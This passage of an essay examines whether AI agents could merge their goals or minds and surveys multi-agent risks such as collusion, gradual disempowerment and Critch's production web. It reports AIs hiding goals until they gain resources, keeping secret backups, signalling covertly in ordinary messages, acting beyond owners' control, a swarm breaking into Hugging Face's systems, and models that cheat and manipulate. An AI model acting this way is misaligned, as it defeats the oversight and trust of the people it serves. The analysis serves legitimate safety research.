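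B can gain by bluffing, though. If B convinces A that it would get 40 from a war instead of 30, Nash's method gives B 45. Critch lists this among the unsolved problems, along with members who exaggerate how much a decision matters to them. Superintelligent AIs might be better than people at finding out each other's true strength, but also at hiding their own. Bargains that depend on power also favor the more powerful side, so AIs that expect to merge may have a reason to arm themselves first.

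The strongest reason to merge instead of dividing things up is that a peaceful division may not last, even with perfect information. If A's 60 units made it strong enough to win nine wars in ten, A could expect 90 − 10 = 80 from attacking and would no longer be satisfied with 60. B would foresee this and might prefer to fight now. A merger avoids the problem because afterwards there is no separate A to attack B.

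Merging has less of an advantage over trade when agents can enforce their contracts. Alexander points out that a merged AI could use each resource for whatever it suits best, but a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker could get most of that benefit by swapping materials. Merging saves them from negotiating each swap, which matters most if they deal with each other constantly and can't foresee what their contracts should cover.

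### Checking the successor

Before an AI shuts itself down, it needs to know that the successor will keep the bargain. Dai thought a new AI would be easier to check than an existing one, because the parties can watch it being built. They could build it at a jointly monitored site and transfer their resources to it gradually, so that neither risks much at any stage.

Merging goals by building a joint successor works well if the successor's goal is written in its code, where both parties can read it. Today's AIs have no such line of code, and nobody can yet read their trained weights reliably enough to confirm a goal. Two AIs could watch every step of a training run and still not know what goal the resulting model had. They could test it, but a model with a hidden goal might behave well until it had the resources to pursue that goal. An AI might also keep a secret backup of itself. The other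 party can see a factory being handed over, but can hardly confirm that no copy of the AI remains on some server.

Reading each other's code does help agents with narrower promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. The method is fragile, since an extra space in one program is enough to prevent cooperation. Critch later showed that different programs can also cooperate, by each searching for a proof that the other will cooperate.

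In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs that could read their opponents' programs. Being able to read an opponent's code made agreements possible, and some of the programs cooperated, but others were still deceptive.

Those programs committed a player to a move in one game, under a referee who ran them as written, but the models that wrote them could submit something different next time. Similarly, a blockchain contract that holds a deposit and pays it out automatically commits the money but not the agent who deposited it. The digital signatures that OpenAI's July swarm adopted could at most prove who had sent a message, not what the sender wanted. AI agents may therefore make many binding agreements well before they can merge, and each agreement they can rely on gives them less reason to merge.

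### Preferences with gaps

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that each member can compare any two options. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* that a sensible agent might not. His example is an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, mushroom or anchovy, and refuses to swap it for the other. No single utility function describes this agent, but it behaves like a committee in which one member prefers mushroom, another prefers anchovy, and either can veto a trade.

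In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview, Wentworth explains that an ideal financial market does not behave like an agent that maximises one utility function, even though nobody can extract free money from it. The market's preferences depend on its past trades, because those trades change who is rich and therefore whose wishes count. Agents can thus gain a great deal from cooperation without ever having a common goal.

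In *Why Not Subagents?*, four years after the original post, Wentworth withdrew part of his argument. He now thought that an agent with gaps in its preferences would miss opportunities and would have a reason to fill the gaps. Suppose a committee of two will receive one of two offers with equal probability. The first gives member A 3 units of utility and takes 1 from member B, and the second does the reverse. If each member vetoes the offer that would hurt it, both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 unit. They have then given up their vetoes and act as though they were maximising the sum of their utilities, so they have merged their goals at least for these offers.

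A reply to *Why Not Subagents?* objects that the argument considers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, in which the agent rejects any trade that one of its members dislikes at the time. An agent could instead choose a good plan at the start and stick to it. It would then accept both offers in the example without adopting fixed weights for all its later decisions. This seems right, so missed gains are a reason to make agreements but not necessarily to adopt one permanent goal.

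Danan and colleagues show that a joint agent's preferences can have gaps too. They then correspond to a set of weighted sums, and the agent prefers one option to another only if the first scores higher on every sum. Suppose two members can't settle on an exact weight but agree that A's should be between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to B. If an option gives A a gain of 3 and B a loss of 1, it is an improvement at every weight in that range, so the joint agent takes it. If A gains only 1 and B still loses 1, the option is an improvement at 0.6 but not at 0.4, so the joint agent has no preference. Members who have settled only part of their bargain can therefore still build a successor, but it will need some rule for the cases they left open.

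Vague beliefs make it harder to merge agents' goals than vague goals do. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), even if all members share the same set of possible probabilities, a group cannot both respect what its members value and satisfy one version of the rule that it must follow their unanimous preferences.

### Companies and countries

People have merged organisations for centuries, with mixed success. When companies merge, their shareholders at least want roughly the same thing, money. The ratio at which old shares convert into new ones sets each side's weight in the merged company, and courts enforce the contract, but the staff keep their own loyalties. Daimler and Chrysler announced a merger of equals in 1998, and Daimler sold most of Chrysler nine years later.

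A union of states is closer to a merging of goals, because the members may want very different things. When Scotland and England formed a single parliament in 1707, Scotland had perhaps a sixth of the population. As the weaker party, it got only 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, or about 8%. Scotland kept its own courts and church, which the treaty protected because the Scots did not trust a mostly English parliament to do so. In 2014, 45% of Scottish voters chose to leave the union.

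In both mergers, the original members survived. Chrysler still had its engineers and factories, and Scotland still had its people, so either could become separate again. A merged AI whose predecessors no longer existed would contain no agent that remembered its old goal and wanted it back. It would also have no reason of its own to split up, since splitting would serve the agreed goal less well. An AI merger could therefore last longer than any human one, and a mistake in the weights would last as long as the merger did.

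### Copies of one model and AIs from different makers

If copies of one AI all want the same state of the world, they already share a goal and only need to coordinate. But copies that serve different customers can still be in conflict, as DeepMind's 100 agents were over cheating. Such copies may still need to bargain, though an agreement is easier to reach because each has a good idea of how the others think.

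Nor would averaging the models' weights settle the matter, because the average of two networks doesn't in general maximise the average of two goals.

AIs from different makers would find it hard to merge their goals because their aims may differ, they can't easily inspect each other, and they don't own the servers they run on. One company's AI can't legally hand that company's computers to a successor it built with a rival's AI. For now, such a merger would require either the owners' consent or AIs that were already beyond their owners' control.

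Dai described a related obstacle in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. An AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't, because the merged AI could not both accept such changes and be sure to keep the bargain. Dai treated this mainly as a problem for safety research, because if merging gives AIs a large competitive advantage, those that remain under human control will lose out to those that don't. He also thought that merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, which would undermine Hanson's hope that AIs might respect people's property because they relied on the same laws.

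Both conclusions depend on agents being able to merge their goals easily, and so far they can't merge them at all. AIs that can't verify one another's goals will need contracts, deposits and courts much as companies do, and an AI under human control can use all of these.

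## Whether separate minds could merge into one consciousness

Two AIs that built a joint successor would merge their goals, but they might have no experiences to merge. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. For example, there is something it is like to taste coffee, but presumably nothing it is like to be the cup. A machine might be able to describe coffee or find it in a supermarket without experiencing any taste.

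Human consciousness is normally unified. If you hear rain while your foot hurts, you experience the two together, which philosophers call phenomenal unity. A related idea, subject unity, means that all the experiences in a system belong to one subject. This definition comes from *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers from both sides of a long dispute about divided brains.

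Two minds exchange information when one person tells another about her toothache. They would share an experience if both people felt a single toothache, which an essay on Oxford University Press's blog calls "mindmelding". A faster and more detailed exchange would not be enough for sharing, because even a perfect copy of one person's toothache in another person's head would be a second toothache. The two minds would become one subject if only one person remained afterwards, who felt the toothache and everything else that either of them used to feel.

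### Joining two brains

In 1971 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined taking half a brain from each of two people and joining the halves in a new body. He wondered whether the halves would struggle or reach a compromise, but Cochrane (2020) points out in *A case of shared consciousness* that Parfit took it for granted that the result would be a single mind. Cochrane thinks this assumption is reasonable, because a single brain is unified by being a large network, and a larger network made of two brains should in principle be unified too.

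In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), the Finnish computer scientists Sotala and Valpola considered how engineers might merge the minds of living people. The two hemispheres of a brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200–250 million nerve fibres. Sotala and Valpola guess that two brains would need a similar number of connections, or at least millions. Implants at the time had far fewer. One that let a person control a robotic hand had 96 electrodes, about one ten-thousandth of even the lowest estimate.

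The brains would also have to learn what each other's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola rely on a model of attention called biased competition. In each area of the cortex, several interpretations of the input compete, and signals from other areas influence which one wins. Because the areas keep influencing each other, most of them settle on the same object at the same time. If two connected brains could influence each other in this way, they would come to attend to the same things. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to need months or even years to grow together with an artificial extension of its cortex, and linking two people through such extensions would come after that.

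An economist and a physicist who merged could notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Sotala and Valpola also think that merging could let two minds assure each other that they share a goal, which AIs that want to merge their goals can't do at present. But they admit that two minds might merge and then discover that their goals differ, as when one communist turns out to be a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could also build a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join a merger.

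Their argument is about how attention and access to memories work, and they state in a footnote that they make no claims about why there is experience at all. They therefore give reasons to think that two brains could work as one, but the conclusion that there would be one subject also requires the assumption that experience follows this kind of organisation.

In a debate with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, which Mind Matters transcribed, the neuroscientist Christof Koch predicted an "abrupt transition" once the number of fibres connecting their brains passed a threshold. Both men would disappear, and a new consciousness with two mouths and four arms would replace them. Since this seems to mean that two people would die, Sotala and Valpola ask whether forcing someone to merge would be murder. Parfit was less troubled, because he thought that what matters in survival is how much of a person's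 psychology continues, and fusion could preserve a good deal of it.

### A hundred feelings

William James made the classic objection in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If twelve men stand close together and each thinks as hard as he can of one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence. James argued that a hundred feelings, however tightly packed, would likewise each remain closed off from the rest. If a hundred-and-first feeling did appear, he thought, it would be an entirely new fact that nobody could have deduced from the others.

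James's problem is now best known as a difficulty for panpsychism, the view that fundamental physical things such as quarks and photons have experiences. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, David Chalmers asks how these experiences could combine into human experience. Subjects seem especially hard to combine, because the existence of two subjects never appears to guarantee the existence of a third made up of them.

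The combination problem concerns minds made of minds. Most materialists don't think neurons feel anything, so they don't need to combine subjects to explain what happens when a surgeon joins two brains. In their view, the cells become organised in a new way, one pattern of activity replaces two, and a new subject arises. Koch's merger works like this, and James's argument doesn't rule it out, since he allowed that a new feeling might arise. His argument does count against the original people surviving as parts of the merged mind, which is probably what a volunteer would hope for.

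In *Combining Minds* (2019), the philosopher Luke Roelofs defends the idea that minds can have other minds as parts. On this view, James's twelve men fail to think the sentence because they are badly connected. Roelofs rejects the assumption that an experience can belong to only one subject. A bruise on your arm is also a bruise on your body, and similarly, a whole mind could have an experience because one of its parts has it. The consciousness of the whole would then consist only of the experiences of its parts, unified in the right way. Two people whose brains became more and more closely linked would not have to cease to exist at any particular moment.

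This is a good answer to the claim that combination is impossible, but it leaves open what unifies the experiences. The philosophers Philip Goff and Gregory Miller have proposed a relation between subjects, called phenomenal bonding, that would make them compose a further subject. *Against Phenomenal Bonding* argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Even if phenomenal bonding does solve it, naming the relation doesn't establish whether two brains need ten connecting fibres or ten million to be bonded.

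### Patients with a divided brain

Surgeons sometimes do something like the reverse of merging minds when they treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two hemispheres. In a typical test, a patient looks straight ahead while the word "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, receives only "dog", so the patient reports seeing "dog" rather than "hot dog". But the left hand draws a fire, because the right hemisphere controls it and receives only "hot".

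This example comes from *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025), which also reports tests of four new patients. Surgeons had cut the whole callosum in three of them. One of these three, TJ, wore a blindfold while a researcher touched her fingers. She found the spot with the thumb of the same hand in all 26 trials, but found the matching spot on her other hand in only 4 of 30, which is no better than guessing. When a researcher put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing.

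The surgeon had intended to cut all the callosal fibres of the fourth patient, BT. According to UC Santa Barbara, an artery became congested, and the surgeon had to leave about a centimetre of fibres at the back. These normally connect visual areas, so Bekir and colleagues expected BT to pass only the visual tests. He passed every test, matching touches between his hands in 10 trials out of 10 and naming objects in either hand. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025), a related brain-scanning study, found that activity in the two hemispheres was still widely coordinated in patients with some fibres left, but that this coordination was severely disrupted in those with none.

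If the remaining centimetre of callosum contained a tenth of the fibres, that would still be at least 20 million, so the finding fits Sotala and Valpola's guess and doesn't suggest that a few hundred electrodes would be enough. Time since surgery may also matter. Bekir and colleagues tested BT about six years after his operation, whereas some earlier patients with similar remnants, tested within months, still had trouble with certain tasks. Bekir and colleagues also suggest that there may be a threshold, since another patient with perhaps fewer fibres left did worse. That would resemble Koch's prediction, but the evidence comes from very few patients, and their test scores don't show how many conscious subjects each patient contained.

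#### One perceiver or two

Many textbooks say that a fully divided brain contains two minds. Yair Pinto and colleagues disputed this in *Split brain* (2017), after testing two patients whose brains had been fully divided by surgery. Neither patient could compare pictures on the left with pictures on the right. But both could tell when something appeared anywhere in view, and they identified it and its location well above chance. Whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words didn't affect their accuracy, even when they were confident in their answers. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but doesn't create two conscious perceivers.

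Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres may cue each other about what they have seen, for instance through eye or face movements too small for an observer to notice. A patient called Joe had earlier done something similar more openly. When researchers flashed a digit on his left, he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. This looks like a guessing game between two agents, but de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the answer all along and only had trouble finding the word.

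None of the three fully divided patients in the 2025 study showed the unity that Pinto had reported. Both results could be correct, because those patients had undergone surgery between six months and three years earlier, while Pinto's two had theirs decades earlier. According to Discover, Pinto and colleagues themselves allow that their patients' brains may have reconnected. In Pinto's later study, *Visual integration across fixation*, a patient could combine information from the two sides on purpose but not automatically, and was unaware of the failure.

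Researchers observe which questions a patient can answer with each hand or in speech, and they have to infer the number of subjects from that. Two subjects who signal to each other well could give the same answers as one subject with poor access to what half the brain has processed. De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto and Volz, agree that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. They propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to imagine something different for each. Researchers would then use a scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers would agree only about a quarter of the time, so a low rate of agreement would be strong evidence against a single mind. De Haan and colleagues also mention stranger possibilities, including two subjects that share some of their experiences and a number of subjects that isn't a whole number.

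### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006, may be two people who share experiences. They are joined at the head, and a thin band of tissue connects their thalami, which relay signals from most of the senses. Cochrane reports that no thorough scientific study of them had appeared in an academic journal when he wrote. The evidence came from television documentaries and newspaper articles. He considers Dominus (2011), *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind*, the most detailed of these.

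With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what both of Krista's eyes see, and Krista can report what one of Tatiana's sees. When Tatiana eats ketchup, which she likes, Krista can taste it and tries to stop her. Each can move some of the other's limbs. They say they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests testing this by having them silently agree on a number up to a thousand and then say it at the same moment.

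Krista and Tatiana also differ in ways that make it unlikely they are one subject. They have different tastes, one can sleep while the other is awake, and they sometimes fight, although a blow hurts both. When Tatiana fell off a sledge and landed on her bottom, Krista said she had felt it but that it hadn't hurt her.

It is harder to tell whether Krista and Tatiana share experiences or only exchange information. If somebody strokes Krista's cheek, both girls may have one and the same sensation, or the signal may cross the bridge between their brains and give Tatiana a separate sensation just like Krista's. The girls would say and do the same things either way. Cochrane compares a shared experience to a note that belongs to two chords. One twin might hear a D with an F sharp, a major third, while the other hears the same D with an F natural, a minor third. Their overall experiences would differ,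 but they would share the D.

Cochrane concludes that the twins most likely do share some experiences. He argues from the general principle that the brain produces particular conscious contents in particular places, so both girls could have access to the same content. This depends on where those places are. If the thalamus only passes signals on, and each girl's cortex then builds its own sensation from them, there would be two sensations. But if Cochrane is right, Roelofs has a real example of an experience with two owners, and Koch is wrong to expect nothing between two separate minds and one.

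### Whether a nation could be conscious

If enough connections can unite two brains, a looser network of many brains might have experiences of its own. The argument for group consciousness has two premises:

1. Any physical system with the right organisation is conscious, whatever its parts are.
2. Some groups of people have that organisation, or could have it.

In "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary group to attack the first premise. Each person in China does the job of one neuron, sending and receiving signals by radio, and together they control an artificial body. For an hour, the nation is organised like a brain. Block strongly doubted that the nation would feel anything. If it wouldn't, consciousness requires more than parts that do the right jobs.

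Eric Schwitzgebel argues in the other direction in "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015). Materialists already think rabbits are conscious. They would presumably say the same of an intelligent alien whose brain was spread over several detachable limbs, or of one with millions of ants in its head instead of neurons. So it can't matter much that the parts of the United States are scattered or that they are living creatures. These parts exchange enormous amounts of information, and the country responds to threats, regulates what crosses its borders and describes itself to other countries. Schwitzgebel sees nothing materialists usually consider important for consciousness that a rabbit has and the United States lacks. His conclusion is conditional, so anyone who finds it absurd can reject materialism instead.

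Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory blocks the argument with an exclusion rule. The theory uses a number called phi (Φ) to measure how integrated a system is, and when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. If two brains each have a Φ of 10 and a thin cable between them gives the pair a Φ of 2, there are two conscious subjects. If a thicker cable raised the pair's Φ to 11, there would be one subject, and the original two would be gone. For the same reason, the United States can't be conscious while its citizens' brains are more integrated than the country is. The Hogan twins can't jointly own one sensation either, because under the theory two conscious subjects can't overlap.

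The exclusion rule has odd consequences. Block had already attacked a similar rule, that a conscious being can't have conscious parts. Suppose tiny spaceships with crews gradually replaced the particles in your body and behaved exactly as they had. You would carry on as before, and it's hard to believe that the crews' consciousness would end yours. Tononi's rule would imply that it does if the crew members' brains were more integrated than yours.

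List doubts that the group agents he and Pettit described have any experiences. In "What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?" (2018), he uses integrated information theory to argue tentatively against the second premise. Each member of a company has a highly integrated brain, but the members are only loosely connected to each other, so the company as a whole probably has no experiences. This argument is reasonable for companies, whose staff communicate by talking and writing, but it would be less convincing for a group of AI systems whose connections to each other were as dense as those inside each system.

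### Counting minds in a language model

We need to know how many minds several AIs have before asking whether those minds could merge. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the main candidates for what counts as one AI mind, which Chalmers set out in 2025.

The first candidate is the model, the trained network that all its copies share. Chalmers rejects it because a model is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation as its instances do, and behaves very differently in different contexts. A physical instance, the model running on particular hardware, is also a poor candidate, because a company may compute one reply in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, with no single machine taking part in the whole conversation.

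A virtual instance follows one conversation wherever its computation takes place. But if the company switches models halfway through, the conversation involves two virtual instances and so, on this view, two minds. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation's context from the one before. The conversation then has one mind throughout, though that mind is spread over several machines and perhaps several models. *Where is the Mind?* objects that this account leaves out something important, and looks for an answer in persona vectors, which are patterns inside a model that correspond to character traits.

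*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) locates the mind in the character that a user seems to be talking to. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had argued that such a character can't have a continuous psychology if several models take turns producing it. The paper argues in response that the character arises as user and model each try to predict the other, not inside a model, and that it can survive a change of model. The paper leaves open whether such characters are phenomenally conscious.

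*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) rejects the whole exercise. It argues that people who ask whether "the AI" is conscious have already assumed, without giving a reason, that there is a subject. In its words, "a research programme has become a grammatical population". This is a fair criticism of anyone who counts conversations and then calls them minds. But the candidates are useful even to a sceptic, because they clarify what the claim that an AI is conscious would be about.

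Different views of what a mind is can give very different counts. OpenAI's July swarm had about 1,200 agents running on two models. It contained at most two minds if minds are models, as many as about 1,200 if minds are threads, and none on the sceptic's view. The count would matter a great deal if AI systems had experiences that could go well or badly. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, asks how connected minds would upset our individualistic ideas about what we owe each other.

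### What copies would have to share

Running copies of a model already share more than any two people do. They have the same weights, and one machine often processes many users' conversations together. But the computation for one conversation normally has no effect on what happens in the others. Sharing machinery in this way doesn't join the copies' contents, any more than two people share thoughts because the same power station lights their houses. (Nor does averaging two models' weights, which connects nothing that is running.)

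Theories of consciousness differ on what else the copies would need. The table shows what three theories imply for a fully divided brain, according to de Haan and colleagues, and extends each to AI.

| Theory | What makes a system conscious | Fully divided brain | What AI copies would need to be one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | A central workspace broadcasts information to the rest of the system | Probably two subjects | One workspace that broadcasts to all of them |
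| Integrated information theory | Its Φ is higher than that of any system it overlaps with | Two subjects | Hardware with a higher Φ as a whole than any of its parts |
| Recurrent processing theory | Signals pass back and forth between stages of processing | Possibly one subject | Unclear, since unity doesn't depend on integration |

Messages between agents probably wouldn't be enough to merge them into one consciousness on either of the first two theories. An agent reads a message board when it chooses to, one post at a time, while the contents of a workspace reach every part of the system at once. Integrated information theory is stricter still, because it applies to the physical hardware rather than the program, and its supporters think ordinary computers have very little integration whatever software they run.

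Engineers could build something closer to a common workspace. At a rough guess of ten bits a second per fibre, the corpus callosum carries about 2 gigabits a second. Fast data-centre links carry a hundred times as much. Copies of one model would also be easier to join than two brains, because the same pattern of activity means roughly the same thing in each copy. The copies might still need training to treat each other's activity as part of their own, much as Sotala and Valpola expect brains to need time.

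On the thread view, there may be a much easier way to merge. A thread continues when a new instance takes over its context, so if someone pasted two conversations into a new one, the next instance would continue both threads. Sotala and Valpola discuss a similar case, in which Albert and Bob merge into "Albob", who remembers both their lives. On some theories of personal identity, Albob is both men, while on others he is a new person, because nobody can be identical with two people. It seems odd that copying and pasting text could fuse two subjects. Either the thread view needs a stricter definition of taking over a context, or the fusion of AI minds, if there are any, is much less dramatic than the fusion of brains.

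### Ability and agency without a merged mind

A group of AIs could outperform every human institution, or meet List and Pettit's conditions for group agency, even if neither the group nor its members were conscious. The July swarm would have broken into Hugging Face's computers in the same way whether it contained no conscious subjects or 1,200.

A merged mind might be less capable than separate ones. Sotala and Valpola expect two directly connected brains to end up with a single focus of attention, so the merged person could draw on both sets of memories but would consciously think about one thing at a time. They suggest an artificial extension of the brain partly because it might support several conscious streams at once. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem could each follow a different approach, which they could not have done as one mind with a single train of thought.

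## What risks and safeguards change when nobody designed the whole

A collective of AIs can do great harm without a merged mind or even a common goal. The last step of the argument about undesigned superintelligence is that nobody would be in a position to correct such a collective. The designer of a single system can test it, change it and answer for what it does, although a designer may fail at all of these. When many owners each control one part, they can test and change only their own, so every part may pass its test while the whole does something none of them wanted.

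### How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI services learn to make phantom restaurant bookings so that they can promise their users more seats. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms count the phantom bookings as demand and raise prices. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty, even though each system has done exactly what its owner asked.

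Testing the systems separately would not have revealed the problem. Developers usually measure a system against past data or a fixed set of tasks, neither of which reacts to it. After release, people and other AIs adapt to the system, so conditions differ from those in the test. Trivedi and colleagues expect this to get worse as systems improve, because a system that exploits a pattern more thoroughly gives everyone else a stronger reason to change their behaviour. Something similar happened in finance during the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and US share prices fell by about 9% before mostly recovering the same afternoon.

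The best-known story of this kind on a larger scale is in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). "Multipolar" means having several powerful parties rather than one. In the story, rival firms sell software that helps managers run companies, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with each other, until this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it. Software and robots replace the remaining staff, who get generous retirement packages.

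At first, people benefit greatly from the production web. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have been harmed. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors with little to examine. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are no longer working for humanity, their factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The machines then gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

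Critch tells the story three times. In the second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies, and the strict countries either give in or lose importance. The ending is the same each time because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

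If Critch is right, shutting down one bad company would achieve little, because another would take its place. He recommends both making each AI care about human survival and reducing competitive pressure.

### Whether faithful AIs would prevent it

Paul Christiano replied that the parts in Critch's story aren't safe. The companies' real aims are encoded in opaque networks of weights tuned for good business practice. Christiano asked why a company whose AIs were faithful to its shareholders would stop benefiting them. He argued that a faithful AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would tell the board, and that if oxygen were running short, AIs that served people would work as hard to secure it as other AIs worked to secure electricity.

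The researcher Carl Shulman applied the same reasoning to governments. The United States, its allies and China control a large part of the world economy and an even larger part of the AI industry, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers honestly warned them that unrestrained competition would kill everyone, including their leaders, they would have a strong motive to make a deal and would be few enough to reach one.

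Christiano also doubted that competition would eliminate companies that spend money on people. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the group's share would have fallen by about half. (If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the group's share falls by only about 30%.) Either way, the group would be far richer than it is today.

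Critch answered that faithfulness comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board often. The meetings slow the company, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Rival companies are then in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two of them each earn 10 if both hold the meetings and 8 if both drop them, but if only one drops them, it earns 12 and the other earns 6. A faithful adviser might well recommend dropping them. Critch therefore thought that new researchers would do more good by working out how such companies, or countries, could reach a bargain than by making each AI more faithful.

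Part of the dispute is about words. Christiano treats an AI that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants as a standard example of an unfaithful AI. The rest of the dispute is about whether faithful AIs could persuade both companies to keep the meetings. Two companies could probably agree to do so, but thousands of companies in rival countries would find it much harder, because each would want proof that the others were complying, and antitrust law might forbid some of the agreements. Governments have had honest scientific advice about climate change for decades and still bargain badly over it.

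Christiano's reply makes extinction by this route look unlikely if the AIs are honest, because hardly anyone would choose to continue once they understood where it led. The reply is less convincing against a milder outcome, in which people give up a little more control each year than they would have liked.

The reply also depends on the AIs being faithful. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, now argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He thinks none of the proposed remedies is reliable yet. His 2021 argument therefore offers some comfort about a future in which researchers have solved this problem, but not about a network of today's models.

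### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the milder outcome into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have mostly served people reasonably well, partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. People also have influence through votes and consumer choices, but these work better when those in charge depend on the voters and consumers. If AIs can do all the work more cheaply, these systems will depend less on people, even if no AI ever seeks power.

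A government funded mainly by income tax has more reason to educate its citizens and keep them fairly content than one funded by oil, and many oil states treat their citizens worse than their wealth would suggest. If a few highly automated companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government might come to resemble that of an oil state. The companies could then use their money to influence the laws, while AI-made media influenced what voters asked for, so people could not count on politics to correct the economy or on culture to correct politics.

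Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway got rich from it and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. So people can lose economic importance without losing power. But Norwegians still do most of the work in Norway, and pensioners have working relatives and once worked themselves. Nobody has tested what happens to a democracy when almost none of its citizens are needed for anything.

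People may also lose the skill to correct AI systems. Trivedi and colleagues describe junior radiologists who learn from scans that an AI has annotated, while their senior colleagues get out of practice and start to miss the same errors as the AI. The doctors confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI then learns from their confirmations. Doctors still formally check the AI's work, but they catch fewer and fewer errors.

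### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AIs can go wrong. One is miscoordination, where agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it together. Two driverless cars may both try to let an ambulance through, but if one has learned to pull over to the left and the other to the right, they can block its path.

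Conflict occurs when agents have different aims and fail to cooperate. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries in a war game. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, often through arms races and, in rare cases, by using nuclear weapons. The models served different countries, but serving them well would have meant avoiding the war.

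Collusion occurs when agents cooperate at other people's expense. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software around 2017. Economists who studied towns and districts with two competing stations found that profit margins rose when both stations had adopted the software, but not when only one had. An inspector who tested either program by itself might have found nothing wrong.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, call this kind of change "agentic alignment drift". Agents that each behave well alone can settle into a harmful arrangement by repeatedly responding to one another. Pierucci and colleagues cite market experiments in which language-model agents divided up products between them without being told to. More worryingly, agents can hide signals in ordinary-looking messages, for example in the timing of an offer or the wording of a product description.

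Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors for these failures, including unequal information, selection for ruthless agents, and an inability to make believable commitments. Another is "emergent agency", where a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack. Most of these factors are familiar from human markets and international politics, but AI agents can act much faster than people, and their owners can copy whichever agent does best.

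### Who could answer, stop it or notice it

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in government: so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to find anyone responsible when it turns out badly. A network of AI agents has the same problem, with even more contributors.

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent hires a forecasting agent from another company, which buys data from a third company's agent, and the hospital runs out of insulin. The data were slightly out of date, but the forecast and the order were each reasonable given the information available. Each owner can truthfully say that its own agent met the usual standard. Tomašev and colleagues note that corporate law solves a similar problem by holding a firm liable as a whole, so that an injured customer need not find out which employee was at fault. They suggest creating something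 like this for groups of agents. But a network that forms for one task and then dissolves lacks a firm's name, address and money to pay damages. A law could instead make all the owners share the damages, which would give them a reason to be careful about which other agents theirs hired.

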